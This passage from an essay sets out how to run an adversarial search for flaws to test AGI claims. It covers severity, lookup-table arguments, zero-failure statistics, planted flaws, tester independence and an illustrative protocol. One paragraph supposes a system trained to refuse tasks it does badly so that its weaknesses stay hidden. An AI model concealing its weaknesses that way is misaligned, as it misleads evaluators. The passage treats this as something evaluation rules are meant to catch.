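A search for flaws needs something like Mayo's books, some evidence that these testers find weaknesses when there are any. Karl Popper wanted scientists to try sincerely to refute their theories, but *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014) objects that sincerity isn't enough unless we can establish how stringent the test was. Go players used KataGo for three years without exploiting its weakness against rings of stones, so the lack of exploits was poor evidence that it had no weaknesses.

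Mayo also separates how well tested a claim is from how probable it is. Physicists thought the Higgs particle probably existed long before they had tested for it well, in about 2012. Similarly, a small update to a reliable system probably adds no new weakness, even if nobody has looked for one.

*Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* criticizes Mayo for taking too long to explain how to calculate the probability of a result if the claim is false. That probability is hard to calculate here because "this system has no obvious weakness" can be false in countless ways. Testers who would quickly notice bad arithmetic might miss a failure to read diagrams, so their detection power (the probability that they would find an obvious weakness if there were one) depends on the kind of weakness. A narrower claim is easier to test severely. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026)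 applies Mayo's idea to one such claim, that an algorithm predicts what its makers intended, using a procedure meant to catch most algorithms that don't.

*The Relativity of AGI* argues that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. That rules out an infallible test, but testers can still reach a sound judgement about one system with a known chance of error.

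### A machine that looks up every reply

A system might survive questioning because it has memorised the answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a team that lists every conversation two people could type in an hour in which one side always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. A machine stores the whole list. When the questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further question, it picks again from the conversations that match everything said so far.

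Block's machine, a worked-out version of Tim Maudlin's look-up table, would pass any one-hour Turing test. Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers had thought of every clever reply it gave. The practical worry for a claim about capability is that a system in which testers find no flaw might only have a very good memory.

The list would be enormous. Block considers an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's test contains 100 such sentences, there are

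(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. This didn't trouble Block, who needed the machine to be only logically possible.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepted that and asked how long a test such a machine could pass if it had to exist physically. Each extra bit of information in a conversation doubles the number of possible conversations, so a table of *S* bits can cover conversations of only about log₂ *S* bits. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, generously allowed the universe a capacity of 10²⁰⁰ bits. That gives

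log₂ 10²⁰⁰ ≈ 664 bits

English carries roughly one bit per letter, or five per word, so the table would run out after about 130 words, which is less than a minute of speech. Even with 10¹²⁰⁰ bits of storage, it would run out after about 800 words.

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber accounted for the time signals need to cross the store, which lowered the limit from about 37 seconds to 27. A machine with a radius of one mile and a realistic storage density would last less than six seconds. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) adds that a table is physically impossible even for a domain just large enough to be linguistically interesting. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) treats how resources grow as the real issue, because a table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation and a machine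 that works out its replies may not.

A long exam rules out a system that only looks up answers, provided the questions are unpredictable. Shieber warns of the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics the system can handle. An outsider reading the transcript can't tell whether the questions were unpredictable, so a published record of a search that found no flaw is weaker evidence for its readers than the search was for the testers, unless the readers have reason to trust them. Testers also have to make sure that nobody is helping the system. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other.

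His argument also shows how a sample of conversations can support a claim about all of them. Suppose a system replies sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations. The chance that it does so in more than 75% of *k* randomly chosen ones is less than

e^(−*k*/16)

which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 140 million for 300. Shieber notes that a judge who chooses each question in the light of earlier answers might do much better still.

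A system could reply sensibly in 99.9% of all conversations and still have an obvious weakness in the rest. Block suggested that a machine might match most people with a fairly small table and some tricks, since people themselves get bored and misread questions. Shieber's limit applies only to complete tables. A language model is far too small to be one, so it must work out many of its replies, but its methods may not work on unfamiliar tasks.

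### No failures in a random sample

If the designers draw tasks at random, they can calculate what a perfect score means. A system with failure rate *p* gets *n* independent tasks right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons who reported complication rates of zero. A surgeon with no complications in 100 operations can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3%.

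The rule assumes independent trials, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. Tests often break this assumption. If 10,000 tasks consist of 100 basic problems with 100 rewordings each, a perfect score may provide little more evidence than 100 independent successes, and the bound is then close to 3% instead of 0.03%. Winkler and colleagues also argue for using prior information when an event has not yet occurred. If hospitals have recorded one death per thousand operations of some kind, a surgeon whose first 30 patients survived has no reason to fear that the risk is 10%.

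A related method works when testers have already seen some failures and want to know how likely a new kind is. The classic estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

(number of kinds of failure seen exactly once) / (number of sessions)

If 12 kinds of failure have each occurred exactly once in 1,000 random sessions, the next session has about a 1.2% chance of revealing a new kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops upper bounds on this chance that hold no matter when the testers stop, so they can't get a misleadingly low bound by choosing when to stop. In the paper's experiments, the bounds also held when one session contained several failures. Like 3/*n*, they apply only to sessions from the same source as those tested.

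### No failures in a directed search

Testers who look for flaws don't draw tasks at random, so the rule of 3/*n* doesn't apply to them. Ten thousand failed attempts by testers with the wrong idea may be weaker evidence that a system has no flaws than ten by someone with the right one. We instead need to know the testers' detection power, which is the probability that they would find a flaw if one existed.

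Let *q* be the probability, before the search, that the system has an obvious weakness, and let *d* be the testers' detection power. A search finds nothing either because there is no weakness or because the testers missed it. The probability that a weakness remains after a clean search is therefore

*q*(1 − *d*) / (*q*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *q*)

assuming that the testers check every report and never announce a flaw that isn't there. With even odds beforehand and 90% power, this is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. With 30% power it is 0.35 / 0.85, or about 41%, so the search has changed very little.

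| Probability of a weakness before the search | After a clean search at 30% power | At 60% power | At 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 9% | 2% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 9% |
| 80% | 74% | 62% | 29% |

The starting probability is partly a matter of judgement. Testers found flaws in several earlier systems with high scores, which is a reason to start high, though a very low error rate on broad tests is a reason to start lower. *ProbeLLM* (2026), an automated search for failures of language models, found a strong correlation (0.864) between a model's average error rate and the number of clusters its failures formed. The paper takes this to mean that models with more errors fail in more varied ways. But some of the correlation may arise because a search that collects more failures has more to sort into clusters.

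A single figure for detection power can obscure which weaknesses are likely to remain. Suppose a weakness is equally likely to involve text or pictures, and the testers would find 90% of text weaknesses but only 10% of picture weaknesses. Their average power is 50%. If the chance of a weakness was 50% before testing, it is 33% after a search that finds nothing. Nine tenths of that 33% comes from possible picture weaknesses, so further testing of text would do little to reduce it.

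Several weak teams can add up to a strong one. If five teams each have 30% power and their chances of success are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

and a clean result from all five brings even odds down to about 14%. But teams that share a background will try the same things and miss the same things. Five teams of language-model researchers might do little better than one, and it would probably be wiser to replace some of them with nurses, primary school teachers or puzzle designers.

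### Estimating how much the testers would find

The most direct way to estimate detection power is to plant flaws and count how many the testers find. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb et al., 2022) does this with image classifiers. The researchers generated simple pictures and trained a network to detect whether each contained a square, but in a way that made it fail on certain combinations of features, such as a particular background with a particular object colour. They then ran search programs that had no list of possible flaws to check, and scored each program on how many planted blind spots it found and how many of its reports were false. Real systems may well have several blind spots at once, and *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), which reused the method, notes that existing programs struggled with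 such networks.

Human testers could be tested in a similar way. Engineers might train 20 copies of a language model to fail at one thing each, such as telling the time from a clock face, and mix them with untouched copies. If the testers find 18 of the 20 flaws, their estimated detection rate is 90%, but with so few flaws the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If the true rate is 68% and the real system had a 50% chance of a weakness before the search, it would still have a 24% chance of one after the testers found nothing.

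The main assumption is that planted flaws are about as hard to find as natural ones. They could be easier to find if, for example, training a model to misread clocks also damages its handling of other pictures, or harder if an engineer who wants the testers to fail plants something very obscure. Engineers can also plant only flaws they can imagine, and before 2022 probably no one would have thought to plant blindness to large rings of stones in a Go program. Finally, testers who know that some copies contain flaws may search harder than they otherwise would.

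The other way is to have two teams search the same system separately and compare their lists. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, which suggests that it finds about half of all flaws. Since it found 15, there should be about 30 in all:

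20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams know of 20 + 15 − 10 = 25, so about five remain. The uncertainty is considerable, since a standard approximation puts the total between the 25 already known and about 36.

This calculation assumes that the teams work independently, that every flaw is equally easy to find, that the system doesn't change between the searches, and that everyone agrees when two reports describe the same flaw. The second assumption is the least realistic. Suppose there are 50 flaws, and both teams find the 10 easy ones. Of the 40 hard ones, the first team finds 10 and the second finds 5, with only one in common by chance. The teams again report 20 and 15 flaws, now with 11 in common, and the estimate is only 27. The method therefore tends to underestimate the number of flaws. It can also overestimate the number if the teams describe the same flaw differently and count it twice,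 or if one team tests only text and the other only pictures, because their lists will then hardly overlap however few flaws there are.

With many testers, a similar formula uses the number of flaws that exactly one tester found (*f*₁) and the number that exactly two found (*f*₂). The number still unfound is at least about

*f*₁² / 2*f*₂

If eight flaws were each found by only one tester and four by exactly two, the estimate is that at least eight more remain unfound. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of estimate to project how much better prompts could still improve a model's performance. It notes that the estimate tends to be low and covers only what the same sampling method would eventually find. The estimate therefore excludes flaws that none of the testers would ever think of.

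Comparing two teams' lists of flaws can't measure their ability to find flaws when both lists are empty, which is when someone wants to know it. The teams would first have to search an earlier system that has flaws. The overlap between their lists would help estimate their ability on the new system, but the estimate would probably be too high, because the flaws that survive in a better system are likely to be harder to find.

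### Effort needed to find the first flaw

Under Legg's rule, a system fails whether testers find its first flaw after ten minutes or after six weeks. A system that lasts six weeks is closer to passing, so testers should record how much work it took to find the first confirmed flaw. Hassabis already treats effort as a scale when he contrasts the minutes needed to find a flaw in a chatbot with the months needed for an AGI.

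The figure is useful even if the search ends without a flaw. Suppose testers come across flaws at a steady average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that they find none in *T* hours is

e^(−*rT*)

If experts find flaws at a constant rate of 3/*T* per hour, they have about a 5% chance of finding none in *T* hours. So if a search of *T* hours finds nothing, we can infer with 95% confidence that finding a flaw takes at least *T*/3 hours on average. If 300 experts find nothing in a month, which is 25 years of labour, we can infer with the same confidence that such experts need more than eight years of labour on average to find a flaw.

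That estimate is too generous if the 300 experts all spend the first morning on the same twenty ideas. They also won't find flaws at a steady rate, because they will try the most likely weaknesses first. The result is most reliable for comparing systems that similar teams have searched in the same way.

The time one search takes to find a flaw is also a noisy measurement. Even if searchers find flaws at a steady average rate, a search has about a 10% chance of finding its first flaw within a tenth of the average time. Several teams should therefore search separately, and the median of their times would be a better guide than the fastest.

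The effort needed to find a flaw depends heavily on the kind of tester. An attacking program found a weakness in KataGo that human players had missed for years, and a strong amateur could then learn the attack. Testers should report who or what did the searching and whether they already knew about flaws in similar systems. Otherwise a system could seem to have become weaker when the testers had only learned about such flaws.

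### Whether the standard moves whenever a machine meets it

Many people once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess, and others later said the same about holding a conversation. When machines succeeded, critics chose another task. A search for flaws can seem to let critics keep doing this indefinitely.

Mayo's own standard makes the charge more serious. She says that a result is bad evidence if the method was practically guaranteed to produce it. If critics would come up with some failure for any machine, however capable, then coming up with one for this machine is no evidence against it. *The Relativity of AGI* says that the lack of a shared definition of AGI encourages such shifts.

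The best reply is that the tasks change but the rule for choosing them stays the same, because each new task must still be one that the comparison group does easily. An optician who replaces an eye chart because the patient has memorised it hasn't changed what counts as good eyesight. *The flawed Turing test* makes a similar point with an analogy from machine learning, where developers keep training data separate from test data. It recommends tests that a system's designers haven't encountered or planned for, and even advises testers to "be unfair". This is good advice only if people can cope with the same surprises.

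Critics can lose under this rule, because honest testers will find no flaw in a machine that can do everything people find easy. Successive versions of ARC-AGI have stayed useful for less and less time, which suggests that suitable tasks are already becoming harder to find. But this reply works only if the testers settle the comparison group and the length of the search in advance. A critic who demands a third month of testing after two months without a flaw has changed the standard. So has one who compares the machine with Einstein instead of ordinary adults, since a machine can pass as Legg's minimal AGI without matching Einstein.

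Defenders of a system can move the standard too. Mayo describes clinical trials at Duke University between 2007 and 2010. More than 100 cancer patients signed up, and a computer model was supposed to predict which chemotherapy would help each of them. A student later revealed that the developers had removed over half of the original samples and kept those that fitted the model best. When researchers elsewhere kept the training and test data separate, the model did no better than chance. One of its developers dismissed their result because they hadn't used his method. An AI company that blames every failure on the prompt or the harness protects its claim in the same way.

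A harder case is a task that someone builds only after seeing a model fail. Mayo tells a story about a Texan who fires at the side of a barn and then paints targets around the tightest clusters of holes. Hits on those targets aren't evidence of his aim. A tester can do much the same with a model's mistakes. If a model fails at random on 1% of tasks, it will fail about ten out of 1,000, and the tester can read a theme into a few of those failures and report it as a weakness.

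The remedy is to test the suspected weakness on new tasks. The tester writes down what kind of task the model supposedly can't do, and someone else then writes ten new tasks of that kind and gives them to both the model and a fresh group of people. A model that fails 1% of tasks at random would fail five or more of the ten about once in 40 million such tests. If the model does fail that many and the people find the tasks easy, the weakness is real, even though the tester got the idea from an earlier failure.

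## How to design the test

The organisers of a search should settle all its rules in advance, starting with which claim they are testing. A claim that a system meets Legg's definition of minimal AGI needs different testers and a different comparison group from a claim that it matches Einstein.

### The testers

Hassabis would recruit several hundred of the world's top experts, who would suit a test of whether a system matches the best human minds. To test a claim about typical people, testers need to be good at guessing what nearly everyone can do but the system can't, and a great mathematician may have no talent for this. The organisers could give applicants a day with an older system whose flaws they already know, and hire the people who find the most. They should still hire from varied backgrounds, because testers who think alike will find fewer flaws between them.

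Deciding how to pay testers is harder. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. One of its conditions is that evaluators accept no payment that depends on their findings, since a company could otherwise buy a favourable report. But testers on a flat fee have little reason to keep trying hard after weeks of finding nothing. A bounty for each confirmed flaw would give them a reason to continue, although it would also make their pay depend on their findings.

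The organisers can get most of both benefits by paying testers a wage plus bounties and having other people, who receive only a flat fee, decide whether a flaw is real. The developer should put the money into a fund before the search starts so that it can't threaten to withhold payment later.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the Forum's more detailed independence rules have large gaps, because they don't cover recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers. In his satirical example, a man leaves the AI company he founded with his sister, gives her his shares and starts an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary.

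The example is a caricature, but one of his objections is hard to answer. An evaluator who wants access to the next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently, even after disclosing the conflict of interest. An AGI test could avoid much of this problem if someone other than the developer picked the testers and no tester evaluated the same developer's systems twice.

Legg would let testers look inside the system. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that safety assessors can work more deeply and flexibly if they have employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot of such access for safety assessments with four outside organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

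Inside access to a system helps testers guess where it will fail. For example, a tester who learns that the training data contains few recordings of people talking over each other can try tasks with overlapping speech. But the same access also lets testers compute strange inputs that no user would ever encounter. A sensible rule is that testers may use the internals to find a flaw but must then demonstrate it with ordinary tasks. If only some teams have this access, the organisers can also compare teams to see how much it helped.

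### The comparison group and the permitted tasks

Burnell and colleagues would use a demographically representative sample of adults, which suits a claim about typical people. The organisers must also decide what share of the sample has to succeed before a system's failure counts. If they require everyone to succeed, one person's lapse in attention can excuse any failure by the system, but if they require only half, the system can fail the test over something that half of all adults can't do. A threshold of 90% seems reasonable for "people can typically do this", though 85% or 95% would be just as easy to defend.

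The size of the sample matters as much as the threshold. Suppose the rule is that 90% of the people tested must succeed. This is how often a kind of task would qualify:

| Share of all adults who can do it | Qualifies with 10 people | Qualifies with 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91% | 96% |
| 80% | 38% | 5% |

If only ten people try each task, many tasks that a fifth of adults can't do would count as easy. Fifty people are enough to keep most of those out. The organisers should recruit people with the senses and language the task requires, and shouldn't use the testers, who have been thinking about such tasks for weeks.

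The test should permit every kind of task except a few. A list of permitted kinds would turn the search back into a fixed test, and developers could prepare for everything on the list. Testers may not withhold information that the answer depends on, write tasks that refer to the system itself, or use inputs that a program has computed from the system's internals. Tasks that need a body are also excluded if the claim is only about cognition.

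The test also needs a rule for refusals. A system that declines to discuss medicine may know a great deal about it, so a refusal doesn't show that the system lacks the ability. But a developer could hide a weakness by training the system to refuse whatever it does badly. The developer should therefore list the forbidden topics before the search, and any refusal outside that list should count as a wrong answer.

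### Harness, time and repairs

ARC Prize's results showed how much a harness can change a score. When a test is meant to support a claim about what a system can do, the developer should choose the harness, provided ordinary customers can get the same one and it contains nothing written for the test. The developer then has little room to blame the harness for a failure or to have its engineers do some of the system's thinking.

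People and the system should get the same tools, including web search if the system has it. A saved copy of the web is safer than a live connection, because nobody can use it to send the system help and the system's searches don't reveal the tasks to outsiders.

Giving the system and people the same amount of time is fair for most tasks, but a developer could run a thousand copies of the system at once and pick the best answer, so the test should also limit spending. A limit of ten times what a person would earn for the same task would let the system reason at length without letting the developer spend $10,000 on a question that a child can answer in a minute.

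The developer shouldn't repair the system during the search. If the developer patches each flaw as testers report it, the final version will have had only a few days of testing, and the patches may work only on the reported examples, as happened with KataGo. The organisers should run a saved copy on computers that the developer can't access. A system that learns from use may keep learning within each tester's sessions, since people do that too, but every tester should start with the same saved copy.

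A developer that fails may repair the system and apply again, which creates another problem. Suppose each search has a 20% chance of missing a certain flaw, and the developer makes trivial changes and applies five times. If the searches are independent, the chance that at least one of them misses the flaw is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

Hawkins (2025) points out in *Improving AGI Evaluation* that repeated queries of the test data have compromised machine-learning competitions in a similar way. The organisers should publish every attempt, and each new search should begin with variations on the flaws found in earlier searches.

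### Confirming a flaw

A tester who suspects a flaw writes a short description of the kind of task involved. Another person, who hasn't seen the original failure, uses the description to write 20 new items. The system attempts each item three times in separate sessions and fails it if at least two answers are wrong. The tester continues to suspect the flaw if the system fails at least ten items.

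One round of this isn't enough when testers submit hundreds of suspicions. If the system really fails 20% of items of some kind, it has a 0.26% chance of failing ten or more out of 20. With 500 such suspicions, the organisers should expect about one false confirmation. They can fix this by having a second writer produce another 20 items and requiring at least ten failures again:

| Share of items the system really fails | Survives one round | Survives both rounds |
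|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.26% | 0.0007% |
| 40% | 24% | 6% |
| 60% | 87% | 76% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The rule catches nearly all severe weaknesses and doesn't penalize the system for kinds of task that it usually gets right. Someone who thinks that failing 40% of easy tasks is bad enough to count should lower the threshold before the search.

The human comparison group is tested last because paying people costs more than running computers. People get the same items as the AI system, with the same wording, tools and time limits. If too few of them succeed, the suspected flaw in the system doesn't count. Testing people also exposes most faulty answer keys.

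A tester might describe a kind of task so narrowly that it amounts to a single trick, or so broadly that the second writer produces unrelated tasks. Limiting the description to 50 words helps, as does requiring that both writers find it easy to vary the setting.

### Disputes, and the panel that was meant to verify AGI

Some disputes will remain, and the developer can't be the judge of them. AGI Society notes that when Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested in September 2026 that AGI was here, neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Legg called the claim premature a few days later. There was no agreed way to settle the disagreement.

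OpenAI and Microsoft once planned to have a referee decide whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Under their partnership, Microsoft would lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once that happened. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows this clause through the companies' statements. The Information reported in 2024 that the companies had privately defined AGI as the point when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

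In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI. Yet the companies announced the panel without defining AGI, setting criteria or naming members, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* pointed out.

It isn't clear whether the panel still exists. In February 2026 the companies said the definition and the process were unchanged, but on 27 April they announced new terms. According to OpenAI (2026), the revenue payments now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to models and products through 2032. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel.

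Willison concludes that the clause is dead. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, because it's unclear from the public documents whether the panel keeps any function. It might still affect when Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end. Under the 2025 terms, those rights last until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first, and the April announcement doesn't mention them. The panel has therefore lost most of its known purpose and probably exists only formally, if at all.

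A panel for an adversarial test should have named members and written rules before anyone submits a system. It should rule only on whether a task was permitted, whether the marking was right, and whether people and the system worked under the same conditions. It shouldn't decide whether a confirmed flaw is important, because that would reopen the definition of AGI after the result is in. If the marking is disputed, members can read the system's answers mixed with people's, without labels, and say which they would accept.

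The organisers have to publish enough for outsiders to judge the search. The AI Evaluator Forum letter calls for openness about methods, findings, access and terms, and about disagreements among evaluators or with company staff. For this test, the report should also give the hours worked, every suspected weakness and why it was confirmed or rejected, the human results, and the share of planted flaws that testers found. The organisers should hold back some of the confirmed items to check later whether a repair works on tasks the developer hasn't seen.

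### Machine testers

Language models can now do part of the searching. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune had one model invent tasks for another model, or for itself, and look for surprising successes and failures. They tried this on models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families and generated thousands of different tasks, which they grouped into dozens of areas of strength and weakness. In surveys, people largely agreed with the method's automatic marking.

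Automated searches, including ProbeLLM and the one that produced the sentence about sleeping cats, are good at finding failures, but they don't establish that the tasks are easy for people. Agreement about marking doesn't establish this either, because people can agree that an answer is wrong without being able to find the right one. The organisers could ask another model to judge which tasks are easy, but even with a fairly accurate judge, most of the tasks labelled easy would be hard. Suppose a machine tester finds 10,000 tasks that the system fails, of which 100 are easy for people, and the judge correctly labels 90% of the easy tasks and 90% of the hard ones. It would label 90 of the easy tasks as easy, along with 990 of the hard ones, so only one in twelve of the tasks labelled easy would be easy.

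A machine tester may also have the same weaknesses as the system it tests. If both misread a picture in the same way, the tester will mark the system's wrong answer as correct. Organisers can reduce this risk by using models from several developers, though these models often make the same mistakes.

The best approach is probably to let machines generate and vary tasks in huge numbers, have human testers pick out the failures that look silly, and then confirm those with people in the usual way. The attack on KataGo is a reason to include machines even when human testers are excellent.

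### Testing reliable work instead

Hawkins thinks that researchers have relied too much on artificial tasks based on their intuitions about intelligence. To test whether a system can reliably do real work, he would apply methods that data scientists use before they deploy a model.

One method is to test a system on work from after its training data ends. Hawkins suggests giving it the papers the inventor of Bitcoin drew on and seeing whether it can produce an equivalent of the Bitcoin paper, provided it has never seen the original or anything later. Another method is to remove a subject from the training data in one language and ask for a textbook on that subject in that language, which would require the system to carry over what it had learned in other languages.

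His third method tests whether a system knows when it is unsure. The system processes documents by the rules of a job manual, and in a few cases the rules conflict. The right response is then to ask for more information or refer the case to a manager. Hawkins varies how much help the system gets:

| Agency required | What the instructions contain |
|---|---|
| High | Process the documents in the inbox according to the manual |
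| Medium | The same, with a warning that rules 7 and 42 may conflict |
| Low | The same warning, and what to do about a conflict |

Trick questions often test two abilities at once, noticing a conflict and resolving it. Comparing results with and without a warning about the conflict would separate them, because a system that succeeds only with the warning can resolve the conflict but doesn't notice it unaided. Testers could borrow this design directly, and it would be easy to run on people.

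The first two methods are much less practical for a finished system. Someone would have to train a new model on restricted data, which would be very expensive, and a single copy of the answer left in that data would invalidate the result. Research published after a system's training ended would be a cheaper source of tasks. Hawkins reports no results for any of the three methods.

His approach is better for a company that wants to know whether a system can do a certain job, or for a definition of AGI based on economic work. It provides weaker evidence that a system meets Legg's definition, because someone still has to choose the jobs in advance. A system could process documents perfectly for a year and still be unable to do a task that never comes up in an office.

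### Judging claims by explicit criteria

Aguilera Briones starts from the claim rather than the system. The framework asks five questions about any definition of AGI:

1. Does it give a test whose outcome independent judges could agree on?
2. Does it require breadth, in a way that the claimant can't adjust after seeing the results?
3. Does it state whether the system must act autonomously?
4. Does it specify the standard of comparison, such as which people?
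5. Does the same rule keep the same meaning over time?

Each answer is low, partial or high, and there is no total score. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. Of the definitions examined, Chollet's and the scale by Hendrycks and colleagues did best, each scoring high on three of the five questions. OpenAI's charter scored partial on all five.

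Legg's proposal, as he described it in interviews, would probably do poorly on the first question because he didn't say how to confirm a flaw. Two honest teams could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same system. The rules for confirmation, comparison groups and appeals are largely meant to fix that. The audit is also a good check on the organisers, because a company that wrote the rules, chose the testers and paid the panel would do poorly on nearly every question.

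But a test could score high on all five questions and still be worthless, because none of them covers how good the testers are at finding failures. Twenty unmotivated people with a precise rulebook, a well-defined comparison group and a fixed deadline would satisfy the criteria and find nothing. The framework is useful for rejecting vague claims, but a claim that passes it still needs a search with a known chance of detecting failures.

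The ten-task test by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage has a similar limitation. AGI Society reports that they named ten very different tasks and would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Anyone can check whether a system meets that standard, which is an advantage. But developers know exactly which tasks to prepare for, and a system can pass while failing two of them completely.

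### An illustrative protocol

The numbers in this protocol are an illustration. Nobody has run it, and other reasonable choices would do.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Claim | The system can do any cognitive task that 90% of adults with an upper secondary education can do at a computer |
| Broad part | 1,000 kinds of task with ten items each; any kind with fewer than eight right answers goes to confirmation |
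| Testers | 240 people in eight teams with different backgrounds; four teams may look inside the system, and one of these runs machine testers |
| Duration | Eight weeks of 40 hours, split equally between the system and an altered copy |
| Planted flaws | 40 in the altered copy, ten each in text, pictures, sound and memory over several days |
| Counting a flaw | The system fails at least ten of 20 new items, then at least ten of 20 more; at least 45 of 50 people get 32 or more of the same 40 right |
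| Appeals | Five panel members, left after the developer and the testers each strike five names from a list of 15 |
| Stopping | The search ends at the first confirmed flaw that survives appeal, or after eight weeks |
| Passing | No confirmed flaw, and testers found at least 36 planted flaws, including at least seven of each type |

If testers find no flaw in the system but also miss too many of the planted flaws, the test is inconclusive. The organisers would have to start again with better testers and new planted flaws. Without this rule, a developer would benefit from a weak search.

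The testers don't know which copy is altered, but they will probably guess after a week or two, so they spend a fixed number of hours on each copy. The search takes 76,800 hours in total, which costs about $7.7 million at $100 an hour. A leading AI developer can easily afford that.

Suppose a system called Alder takes the test. In the broad part, it does well on 997 kinds of task. The other three go to confirmation, where it fails at most four of 20 items on each, so none of them counts against it.

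The testers then submit 620 suspicions about Alder. In nine cases, Alder fails at least ten of the first 20 items. The second round eliminates two of these, and six more are ruled out because too few people succeed. In one of the six, only 31 of the 50 people can work out from a drawing whether a tangled rope would form a knot. The developer appeals against the remaining case, and the panel upholds the appeal because the marking accepted only one of two sensible readings.

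The testers also find 37 of the 40 planted flaws, with at least nine of each type, so Alder passes. If the chance of a weakness was 50% before the search, it is now about 7%. With only 40 planted flaws, the testers' true detection rate could be as low as 80%, which would raise the chance of a weakness to 17%. The chance is higher still if natural flaws are harder to find than planted ones.

A second system, Birch, does slightly better than Alder in the broad part, with 998 good results and no trouble in confirmation. On the ninth day of the search, a primary school teacher shows it a photograph of a worksheet. The pupil has crossed out an answer and drawn an arrow to a new one in the margin, but Birch reads out the crossed-out answer.

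She describes the kind of task as reading a handwritten page on which the writer has moved or cancelled something with arrows and lines. Another writer, who hasn't seen the worksheet, writes shopping lists, seating plans and recipes. Birch fails 17 of the 20 items, and then 16 of the next 20. Forty-nine of the 50 people succeed. The broad part had included plenty of handwriting, but all of it was neat.

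The developer appeals, arguing that the photographs were too small. The panel reruns the items at twice the size, and Birch still fails 15 of the first 20. The developer then shows that Birch gets 18 right if the instructions tell it to look for arrows. The panel rejects this too, because the people who took the test had no such hint and the harness was set before the search.

Birch therefore fails, after 240 testers have spent about 8,600 hours on it. The developer can repair it and apply again, but the new testers would start with arrows and crossings-out in places the old items never used, such as maps and sheet music.
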